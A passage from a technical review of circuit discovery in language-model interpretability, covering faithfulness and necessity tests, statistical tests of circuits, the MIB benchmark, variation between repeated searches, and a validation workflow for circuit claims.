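A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. When Li and Subramani repeated the study with features from sparse autoencoders, 256 features appeared in at least half of the IOI circuits. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making the name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, which is the same in every prompt, while the features that pick out the name vary. Requiring nodes to recur had therefore removed the part of the mechanism that chose the answer.

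Feature circuits were otherwise much like neuron circuits in this model. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Their main advantage was their smaller size, about 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Ablating even these more specific circuits considerably reduced accuracy on other tasks. On the four tasks where a circuit mattered, ablating the task's own circuit removed at least 55% of the original accuracy, and ablating another task's circuit removed 26% to 31%.

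The Boolean task shows that a control is informative only if the model can do the task. Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the test expressions right, about the same as guessing "true" or "false" at random. Ablation could hardly reveal the circuit for a skill the model lacked, so necessity near zero was unsurprising.

The study covers models of up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both specific and consistent, and results may differ for tasks with several steps.

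#### Changing the wording

Li and Subramani measured consistency on prompts of the same kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit also works on other versions of its task. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks, including seven of IOI, used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, and tested the circuits on other variants of the same task. A circuit from one variant was faithful on the other in fewer than half of the pairs.

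The overlap between the circuits' edges would not have predicted this very well. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. A claim that a circuit performs IOI therefore needs a test on sentences built differently from those used in the search, not just on the same template with new names.

### Three hypothesis tests

Researchers who compare a circuit with random sets must also decide how large a difference is convincing. Statisticians use hypothesis tests for this. They calculate how likely data at least as extreme as theirs would be if a null hypothesis were true, and reject that hypothesis if the probability, called the *p*-value, is below a limit such as 0.05. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed such tests for three ideals: that a circuit performs as well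 as the model, that removing it removes all information about the task, and that it contains no unnecessary edges.

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal. A circuit passes if the data do not contradict this, so passing is weaker evidence than it may sound. A poor circuit could pass if it is tested on only a few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

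**Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the full model, each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts. With Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's on the same prompt, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<\epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which allows a true share between 40% and 60%. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share and 50%, and the *p*-value comes from the binomial distribution. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, much too low to pass.

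The test does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that fell slightly short of the model on every prompt would fail, while one that was far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The test rules out a consistent bias in one direction, but it cannot replace a measure of faithfulness.

**Independence.** If the circuit performs all of the model's computation for the task, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task. The null hypothesis is therefore that the scores of this remainder are unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts. The researchers measured the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. They shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times and recalculated HSIC each time. The *p*-value is the share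 of shuffles that gave a higher HSIC than the unshuffled scores.

This test can detect information that *N* would miss. Removing a circuit might lower the average logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1, but if the damaged model still did slightly better on the prompts where the full model scored highest, some information would have survived. However, the test measures only how scores vary, not how high they are. If the damaged model still had a logit difference of exactly 3.5 on every prompt, its scores would not vary with the full model's, so the circuit would pass despite being unnecessary.

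**Minimality.** For each edge in the circuit, the researchers measured the average absolute change in score when they removed that edge. To find out how much removing an irrelevant edge would change the score, they added a random input-to-output path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. Repeating this gave 10,000 reference values for IOI and greater-than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.

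The null hypothesis is that removing the edge has a larger effect than removing a random edge more than 90% of the time. Suppose removing a circuit edge has a larger effect than removing 8,700 of the 10,000 random edges does. If the true share were 90%, a count that low would be very rare, so the researchers would reject the null hypothesis and call the edge unnecessary.

Testing many edges increases the risk of a false alarm. In a circuit of 100 edges, a 5% error rate could wrongly flag five good ones. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 edges, a *p*-value would have to be below 0.0005 instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

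#### Which circuits passed

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were planted circuits in transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted circuits | pass | pass | pass |
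| Induction | fail (3%) | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail | conflicting reports |
| IOI | fail (24%) | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail | fail |

The percentages are the share of prompts on which the circuit outperformed the model. The planted circuits passed every test, so the ideals are achievable, at least in a model built to meet them. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test according to the paper's main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from the random ones.

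Shi and colleagues were able to prune the circuits that failed on minimality. Starting with the least important edges, they could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But any test that removes one part at a time can also label edges unnecessary because they back each other up, so some of the IOI circuit's "unnecessary" edges may belong in a complete account of the model.

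#### Comparison with random circuits

No circuit found in a trained model met all three ideals, so Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit from complete paths between input and output. If they had picked edges separately, many would not have been on such a path, and almost any real circuit would have outperformed the random ones.

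A circuit passes if it beats significantly more than 90% of random circuits. At a significance level of 0.05, that means beating at least 96 out of 100.

The IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction circuits were all more faithful than random circuits of the same size, so size alone cannot explain their faithfulness. The IOI and greater-than circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

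The necessity test compared the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could therefore include edges of the real circuit.

Oddly, in tests with larger random circuits on IOI and greater-than, corrupting every edge in the model did less damage than corrupting only the circuit. On IOI, for example, corrupting every edge could reduce the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1, which leaves the two names about equally likely. Corrupting only the circuit could reduce it to −1.0, because the mixture of clean and corrupted values favours the wrong name. The effect disappeared when the researchers used zeros as the replacement values. They concluded that the damage from removing a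 circuit is not enough to judge it, particularly when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

### Keeping false edges out

Shi and colleagues look for unnecessary edges in a finished circuit. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, applies statistical control while selecting the edges. It selects edges by how much each contributes, using a single threshold for the whole model, and uses a threshold based on a null hypothesis to limit the family-wise error, the chance of even one false selection. The aim is to exclude "ghost" components, the paper's term for those that rank highly but have no effect when researchers intervene on them.

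Testing each edge separately requires a correction for multiple comparisons because a model has so many edges. If all of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges were irrelevant to a task, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still select about 1,600, more than many published circuits contain. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for each edge to about 0.0000016, keeping the chance of selecting any edge to at most 5%.

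Such a strict limit also makes it easier to miss edges with small but real effects, including those of backup heads. It doesn't exclude general-purpose edges, because their effects are real, so a circuit can have no false edges and still not be specific to its task.

### Triangulation across languages

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) requires a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient across languages, scripts or writing styles. This is meant to exclude circuits that respond to a surface feature of the prompts, such as the fact that they are all in English.

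Long's main example is translation into French, where the model may have to choose between a masculine, a feminine and a gender-inclusive form. The score is the model's preference for inclusive forms such as "iel". Researchers would translate each source sentence into several languages without changing its meaning, including what it implies about gender, and then run four kinds of intervention:

1. Ablate the circuit. The score must change by at least a set amount.
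2. Patch in the circuit's activations from a sentence that calls for a different gender. The score must move in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
3. Patch in its activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language. The score must stay almost the same.
4. Patch only components that carry the identity of the language. Again, the score must stay almost the same.

The circuit may differ between languages, as long as it plays the same role. Activations from a German sentence may not fit directly into an English run, so Long allows a learned map to convert them. Researchers would train the map on separate examples and limit how far it can distort the activations, so that it doesn't perform the computation attributed to the circuit.

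The circuit's overall score is the share of interventions that give the predicted result. It has to reach a cut-off in every language, not just on average. If the cut-off is 0.75, a circuit that scores 0.92 in English, 0.88 in German and 0.61 in Spanish fails, even though its average is 0.80.

Long would set the cut-off for accepting a circuit by running the same interventions on placebo circuits, which are random or chosen to predict something irrelevant, such as the language. Researchers willing to tolerate a 5% false acceptance rate would raise the cut-off until only about 5% of placebos pass. The cut-off is then based on a chosen error rate rather than an arbitrary figure such as 85% faithfulness.

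The rule is a proposal, with a plan to compare it with existing tests on several models. Because it combines all interventions into a single score, a circuit could fail every ablation and still score 0.90 if ablations made up only 10% of the interventions. Researchers would therefore need to report the four kinds of intervention separately. The sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running, so it is weaker than a test of the circuit alone. The rule also doesn't include a comparison with other tasks, so a component that carries the meaning of a sentence for every purpose could pass in all the languages.

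## Whether different searches find the same circuit

Researchers often check a search algorithm by running it on a task whose circuit an expert has already traced by hand. A match between the two circuits supports both. If the circuits differ, the search may have failed, the expert may have missed something, or the model may contain several circuits that would pass the same tests.

### Scoring a search against an expert's circuit

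Conmy and colleagues treat a search as a classifier that labels each edge as inside or outside the circuit, and they treat the expert's circuit as correct. The true-positive rate is the share of edges in the expert's circuit that the search also selects. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that the search selects.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the reference circuit, and a search returns 80 edges, 40 of them in the reference circuit. The true-positive rate is 40 / 50, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 40 / 950, or about 4%. Both rates look good even though half of the edges the search returned are wrong. A low false-positive rate is easy to achieve because a circuit is a small part of its graph.

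Each setting of the search's threshold gives a pair of rates, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a random edge from the key ranks above a random edge from outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

By this measure, ACDC did better than subnetwork probing and a gradient-based ranking of heads on IOI, the greater-than task, and a tiny transformer that reverses a list. On greater-than, the experts had already found every edge that ACDC kept, which is good evidence that it added nothing false. ACDC also recovered all five types of component in that circuit, but this is weaker evidence that it missed nothing, because a search can find every type without finding every component of each type. The results also depended on the settings. For example, ACDC did well on the docstring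 task when it used that task's own metric.

Newer searches have not settled whether different methods find the same circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a learned mask that matched the hand-found IOI circuit more closely than older methods did, but ACDC still matched the greater-than circuit more closely. The paper suggests that greater-than is harder for the mask to learn because the task has many right answers.

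Zheng and colleagues measured how much of the IOI circuit found by hand each search recovered when it could select 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. Their learned mask recovered about as much as patching one node at a time, and more than the other methods. The other learned masks recovered much less, even with 200 nodes. On the acronym task, their mask found four of the eight heads in the published circuit.

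This comparison puts the searches at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues' nodes include single neurons as well as heads, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks but only 144 heads. Wang and colleagues included no neurons in their circuit, so every neuron a search selects takes up a place without improving the search's score, even if the neuron matters to the task.

#### When a search ranks the backups first

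A search can also disagree with an expert because it handles self-repair differently. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored groups of heads in the IOI circuit by how much patching each group reduced the logit difference. The Name Mover Heads scored 0.14 and their backups scored 0.74, so a search using these scores would rank the backups first.

They then repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their clean values so that those components could not compensate. Over many choices of which components to hold, the Name Mover Heads averaged 1.16 and the backups 0.60, the order Wang and colleagues would expect. The new scores agree with the expert circuit partly because Wang and colleagues found the Name Mover Heads with path patching, which also stops other heads from responding.

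### Similar circuits that behave differently

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argued in 2024 that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap alone. If a circuit is a chain of ten edges from the input to the output, a search that finds nine of them has a true-positive rate of 90%, but the missing edge breaks the chain and the circuit it found does nothing. Similarly, many heads in the EAP circuits for subject–verb agreement had no incoming edge.

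Two searches can also find different circuits that work equally well. If either of two heads can supply the same information, one search may keep the first head and another the second. Overlap with an expert's circuit therefore measures whether a search picked the same components as the expert. A separate ablation is needed to test whether the choice of components matters.

### Planted circuits

An expert's circuit may be wrong, so researchers also test searches on models whose circuit they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program determines what every component does, without any training. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, uses models trained to implement a known circuit. These are a more natural test because their weights come from training, as an ordinary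 model's do.

Even a compiled model can have more than one correct circuit. In the X-Proportion task, the model reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For *a, x, b, x*, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The compiled transformer has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the MLP block in the first layer and the head in the second.

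Conmy and colleagues ran three searches on this model, and none recovered the full circuit. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the direct edge from the input to the second head. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge, and positions are the same in every prompt.

- **Zero ablation** deletes the positions, so the head stops working and the edge belongs in the circuit.
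- **Resampling** replaces the edge's value with its value on another prompt, where the positions are identical. Nothing changes, so the edge does not belong in the circuit.

The answer key contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the searches used resampling ablation. When Miller and colleagues replaced those edges with the ones needed under resampling, all three searches recovered the circuit perfectly. They got the same result on the list-reversing model.

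They had also changed two of the searches to score edges directly. The earlier versions scored nodes and then included every edge between two important nodes, which can be wrong even when all the node scores are right. The perfect results therefore required scoring the same units, edges, as well as using the same ablation.

Differences in how components are ablated weaken many comparisons between automated searches and hand-found circuits. Wang and colleagues tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages, while most searches use values from matched corrupted prompts. Some of the disagreement between the hand-found circuit and the search results may come from this difference. In a compiled model, researchers can read the program to see which edge caused a disagreement, but an ordinary language model has no such program.

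### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare searches under fixed conditions. Its circuit track covers four kinds of task (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit circuits, or scores for every component, and the organisers test them on private prompts. For IOI, these prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

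A single score would depend on the circuit's size, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\qquad\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk$$

Here *f* is faithfulness measured with the logit difference, and *C*ₖ is the circuit containing a fraction *k* of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases as circuits give the right answer a larger logit advantage, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

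Mueller and colleagues also followed InterpBench's approach and trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit. They could therefore compare how well a search recovers planted edges with how well its circuits reproduce ordinary models:

| Search | Planted circuit, area under ROC curve | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
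| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, resampled values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge one at a time gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, but in the model with a planted circuit it ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few prompts because this method is slow. They also note that the effect of patching a single edge may not predict what happens when many are missing. EAP with mean values ranked the planted edges better than EAP-IG with blended inputs, yet its circuits were much less faithful in the ordinary models. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ, but they show that a method's success on one planted circuit is a poor guide to how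 faithful its circuits will be in other models.

All the CMD scores in the table come from tests with resampled values. Mueller and colleagues expected searches that also used resampling to do best, because they selected circuits under the same conditions as the test. This is the same effect as in the X-Proportion experiment.

#### Recent results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three teams that competed on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three attribution methods and a learned mask. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this combination reached a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 2.43, compared with a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

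Those two scores can't describe the same circuits, because if faithfulness averages 2.43 across the range, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The method must have produced one set of circuits that strongly favors the right answer and another that reproduces the model's behavior. A method's rank on the benchmark is therefore not evidence that it has found *the* circuit for a task.

The gap has since widened. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, trained a mask at randomly chosen circuit sizes to produce a single ranking of all components. Their method ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model scores 1, so the circuits' preference for the right answer, measured from the fully ablated baseline, was on average more than five times the model's.

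Arora and colleagues themselves identify two problems with CPR. It has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half of the weight, while those with 0.1% to 1%, where researchers would hope to find a readable circuit, get less than 1%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises to 1 when the circuit includes the whole model.

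Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the benchmark's public prompts to test the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. Across twelve combinations of model and task, those circuits had an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for circuits from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, which they had not tuned for the benchmark. Random edge circuits in the original benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so by this measure the leading method's circuits resembled the models less than random ones did.

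The method still has strengths. Arora and colleagues trained the mask to maximise the logit difference, and it did. On the same prompts, its circuits also became faithful at smaller sizes, and it scored higher than Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method on a metric that emphasises small circuits and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. But CPR is a poor basis for choosing a search when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, including its uncertainty.

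Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method did better when the test was to remove the circuit. They trained it by patching the circuit, while Arora and colleagues trained theirs by patching everything else. Each method did best on the test that most resembled its training.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

These comparisons assume that there is one circuit to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption by running the same search many times on the same task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to produce the target. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with newly sampled words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

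By the usual standards, the circuits were good. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44%, or one prompt in 225, in the other six. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. But they were far from identical. The table shows how far their edges overlapped, as an average Jaccard index (1 would mean identical circuits):

| Model | Two runs, same band | Two runs, different bands |
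|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, two runs on words from the same frequency band had an index of only 0.385. Using different bands lowered it by another 0.019, a statistically reliable difference. A researcher who had run the search once per band might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

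The researchers checked this by taking the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions and adding those it had selected for only one band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the added edges came from, whereas edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The small advantage for that band disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation.

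Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The previous-token and induction mechanism, which experts already knew, was especially stable, with between 85% and 100% of it appearing in every condition. Many of the edges found in only one condition came from heads that attend mostly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

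This helps explain how so many different circuits can all be necessary. Two circuits with nothing in common could hardly both be sufficient and necessary, because removing one would leave the other to do the task. These circuits share the part that contributes most to performance on the task, so removing any of them removes that part. Passing the necessity test therefore doesn't show that a circuit's other edges are correct.

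Some results are less consistent with a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, circuits found with common words transferred better in four of the five models, and the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

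They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms by training small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the same series of tests detected the difference. But the tests worked with edges between whole components, so they could have missed a head that internally handles rare and common words differently.

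#### Variation between methods and samples

Circuits found by different searches overlap even less than those from repeated runs of one search. On the copying task, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 with those from ACDC. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Li and Subramani also found little overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits on six other tasks.

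Attribution scores also change with the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores, the kind EAP-IG produces, vary widely between inputs. One team in the shared task noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. The sign indicates whether the edge helps or hinders the right answer.

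That team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Compared with EAP-IG, this and two other changes to edge selection lowered CMD on IOI from 0.03 to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and from 0.02 to 0.01 in Qwen 2.5, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simpler method with ACDC, keeping the edges that most runs had selected, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

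### One circuit for several mechanisms

A search can also return a single circuit where the model uses more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the researchers deliberately mixed two tasks in equal parts and ran EAP-IG on the mixture. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one of the boxes contains. These are the results in Llama 3.1 8B, with each circuit containing 5% of the model's edges:

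| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful as the separate ones. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher could not have told from the faithfulness scores that the mixed circuit was two circuits combined.

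Researchers also compared circuits from different versions of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One-way transfer may mean that one version needs everything the other needs, plus something more, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap.

The pattern was clearest in entity binding. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The further apart two positions were, the fewer edges their circuits shared and the worse the circuits transferred. But circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. This agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' results for copying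 and suggests that the number of mechanisms depends on the task.

The counts may overstate the variety. The researchers treated a transfer as a failure only if the loss was larger than the uncertainty from their choice of test prompts, but that threshold does not account for variation in the search itself. Two runs on the same version might also have produced circuits that transferred imperfectly. Comparing such runs would show how many of the failures reflect different mechanisms.

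One proposed remedy is to group prompts with similar attribution scores before searching, then find a circuit for each group. Its proponents regard the groups as hypotheses to test rather than established mechanisms. A group could reflect instability in the scores, so it would need to reappear with new prompts.

### Whether the tests could ever pick out one circuit

More prompts and more careful searches might reduce this variation, but they would not help if several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and Maniu's team trained small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation, which is possible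 only with networks that small.

The study found that a network could contain several circuits that made no errors, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

Two different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answer for every input, so testing only the output cannot distinguish them. Intervening on intermediate values can help, because the first algorithm computes "A or B" while the second computes "A without B". But a network may contain units that match the intermediate values of both algorithms, in which case both pass the intervention tests.

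A perfect score therefore can't show that a circuit is the only one that fits. The result does not prove that every circuit in a language model has alternatives, since these networks are far smaller. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their circuits shared a recognisable core and differed mostly in supporting edges, which is a milder problem than two unrelated algorithms that both fit.

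### What agreement with an expert is evidence of

Circuits found by an expert and by a search algorithm are not independent results. Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate what experts were already doing, so both patch components and keep those that change the output. They often use the same sentence templates too. If the corrupted prompts preserve the information that a name should come next, both methods will miss the components that supply it and can agree on a circuit that lacks them.

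Agreement does support the expert's list of parts. If a search of the whole graph returns the same heads, the list probably doesn't depend on how the expert happened to search. The evidence is stronger if the search uses a different method, such as training a mask instead of patching edges one at a time, or differently worded prompts. Even then, the search has not tested the roles the expert assigned to the heads.

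Disagreement between searches needs more investigation before it counts against either circuit. For instance, the IOI circuit leaves out MLP blocks by design, and Arora and colleagues found that MLP blocks accounted for much of the disagreement between their ranking and other methods' rankings. A fair comparison has to use the same units, type of ablation and performance measure for both circuits.

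Comparing an expert's circuit with one found by a search also requires a baseline for how similar the circuits from repeated runs of the search are. If two runs had a Jaccard index of only 0.385, as they did on average in Pythia-1.4B, a seemingly low index of 0.40 between the expert's circuit and the search's would mean that the expert's circuit was as close to the search's as another run would be. Researchers could then start with the edges found by both and separately test adding those found only by the expert and those found only by the search. If both additions improved performance about equally on every kind of prompt, the two circuits would probably describe the same mechanism and differ only in which interchangeable edges they kept.

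## The validation loop, run by people and by AI agents

A circuit's first test often leads to another search. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads and the model still predicted the right name, they searched again and found the backup heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe manual circuit work as a repeated cycle of locating components, interpreting them and evaluating the result. Automated pipelines usually stop after measuring sufficiency.

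### The steps

The tiny model that reports what share of the letters so far are "x" makes a simple example of the whole loop:

1. Locate a candidate circuit, by hand or with a search. Here it is the first MLP block and a later attention head.
2. Form a hypothesis about each part. Perhaps the block marks every "x" and the head averages the marks.
3. Predict the result of an intervention before running it. For the letters *a, x, b, x* the model outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. If the hypothesis is right, giving the block its "x" output at the first position should change these to 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75.
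4. Run the intervention and compare.
5. If the prediction fails, revise the hypothesis or the circuit and repeat.
6. When nothing is left to revise, test the result once on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The prediction in step 3 has to be specific. Almost any useful component would pass a prediction that the output will change somehow.

### What to do after each result

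For the circuit as a whole, the predictions are that sufficiency (*S*) and necessity (*N*) will both be high. The combination of scores suggests what to do next:

| *S* | *N* | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | the model has another route | search the complement for backups |
| Low | High | the circuit does only part of the work | find the missing partners |
| Low | Low | the components are the wrong ones | discard the candidate |
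| High | High | the circuit may be right, or too large or too general | run the controls |

If *S* is 88% and *N* is 32%, for example, the researcher keeps the circuit ablated and repeats the search on what remains. If ablating the newly found components along with the circuit raises *N* to 90%, those components made up most of the second route. The researcher can add them to the circuit, or leave the circuit unchanged and claim only that it is one of at least two routes.

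When *S* is low and *N* is high, the researcher keeps the candidate intact, ablates everything else, and then restores other components to see which raise *S*. Restoring them one at a time can miss components that work only together, like the inputs of an AND gate. It is safer to start from the full model and remove components outside the candidate until *S* falls. The missing components are often of a type the first search excluded, such as MLP blocks.

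A high necessity score alone is weak evidence that a circuit is good. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares several search methods on multiple-choice exam questions. The circuits they found differed in how well they reproduced the model's answers, but removing any one of them left the rest of the model scoring close to random. *S* could therefore distinguish the better circuits from the worse ones, while *N* could not.

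If both scores are near zero, the researcher should check that the model can do the task at all and, if it can, discard the candidate. If both scores are 40%, the candidate may supply 40% of an effect that adds up across many components. In that case, the researcher should keep the candidate and look for other components to add to it.

If both scores are high, the controls come next. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used 500 prompt pairs per model for the search and the rest for evaluation. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, random edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Three searches on different samples of pairs gave circuits with a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. The circuits transferred unevenly to related animacy tasks, so the paper narrowed its claim and warned against calling them universal animacy circuits. A failed control often calls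 for narrowing the claim rather than changing the list of edges.

Controls can also be part of the search. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) took the 50 heads that ranked highest in a first screen and tested each one in two ways. The first test removed the head's output from a prompt that asked for a fact. The second inserted that output into a prompt with the same context but a different question, to see whether the fact became more likely anyway. The paper kept only heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt three matched control tasks, then selected the 20 with the best combined score, although a combined score can hide a poor result on one of the two tests. To check the whole procedure, the paper ran a second search that suppressed a growing group of heads together.

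### Why the last test needs new prompts

Each revision involves choosing between versions of a circuit by their scores on the evaluation prompts, and those scores depend partly on luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions, each of which would get 80% of all possible prompts right. On a sample of 100 prompts, their scores will typically vary by about 4 points either way. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on the sample but only about 80% on new prompts. This gap is smaller when versions make many of the same errors, as versions of one circuit do, but it grows with the number of revisions.

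The remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets before starting: one for the search, one for choosing between versions, and one for the final test. If the circuit fails the final test and the researcher revises it, the prompts from that test have become part of the search, so the revised circuit needs to be tested on new ones.

Writing down the pass mark in advance also prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, set out its hypotheses, analysis and decision rule in writing before anyone inspected the measurements, then ran the analysis once. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and it is easier to believe because nobody could have adjusted the analysis to produce it. Circuit researchers could do the same with *S*, *N* and the controls.

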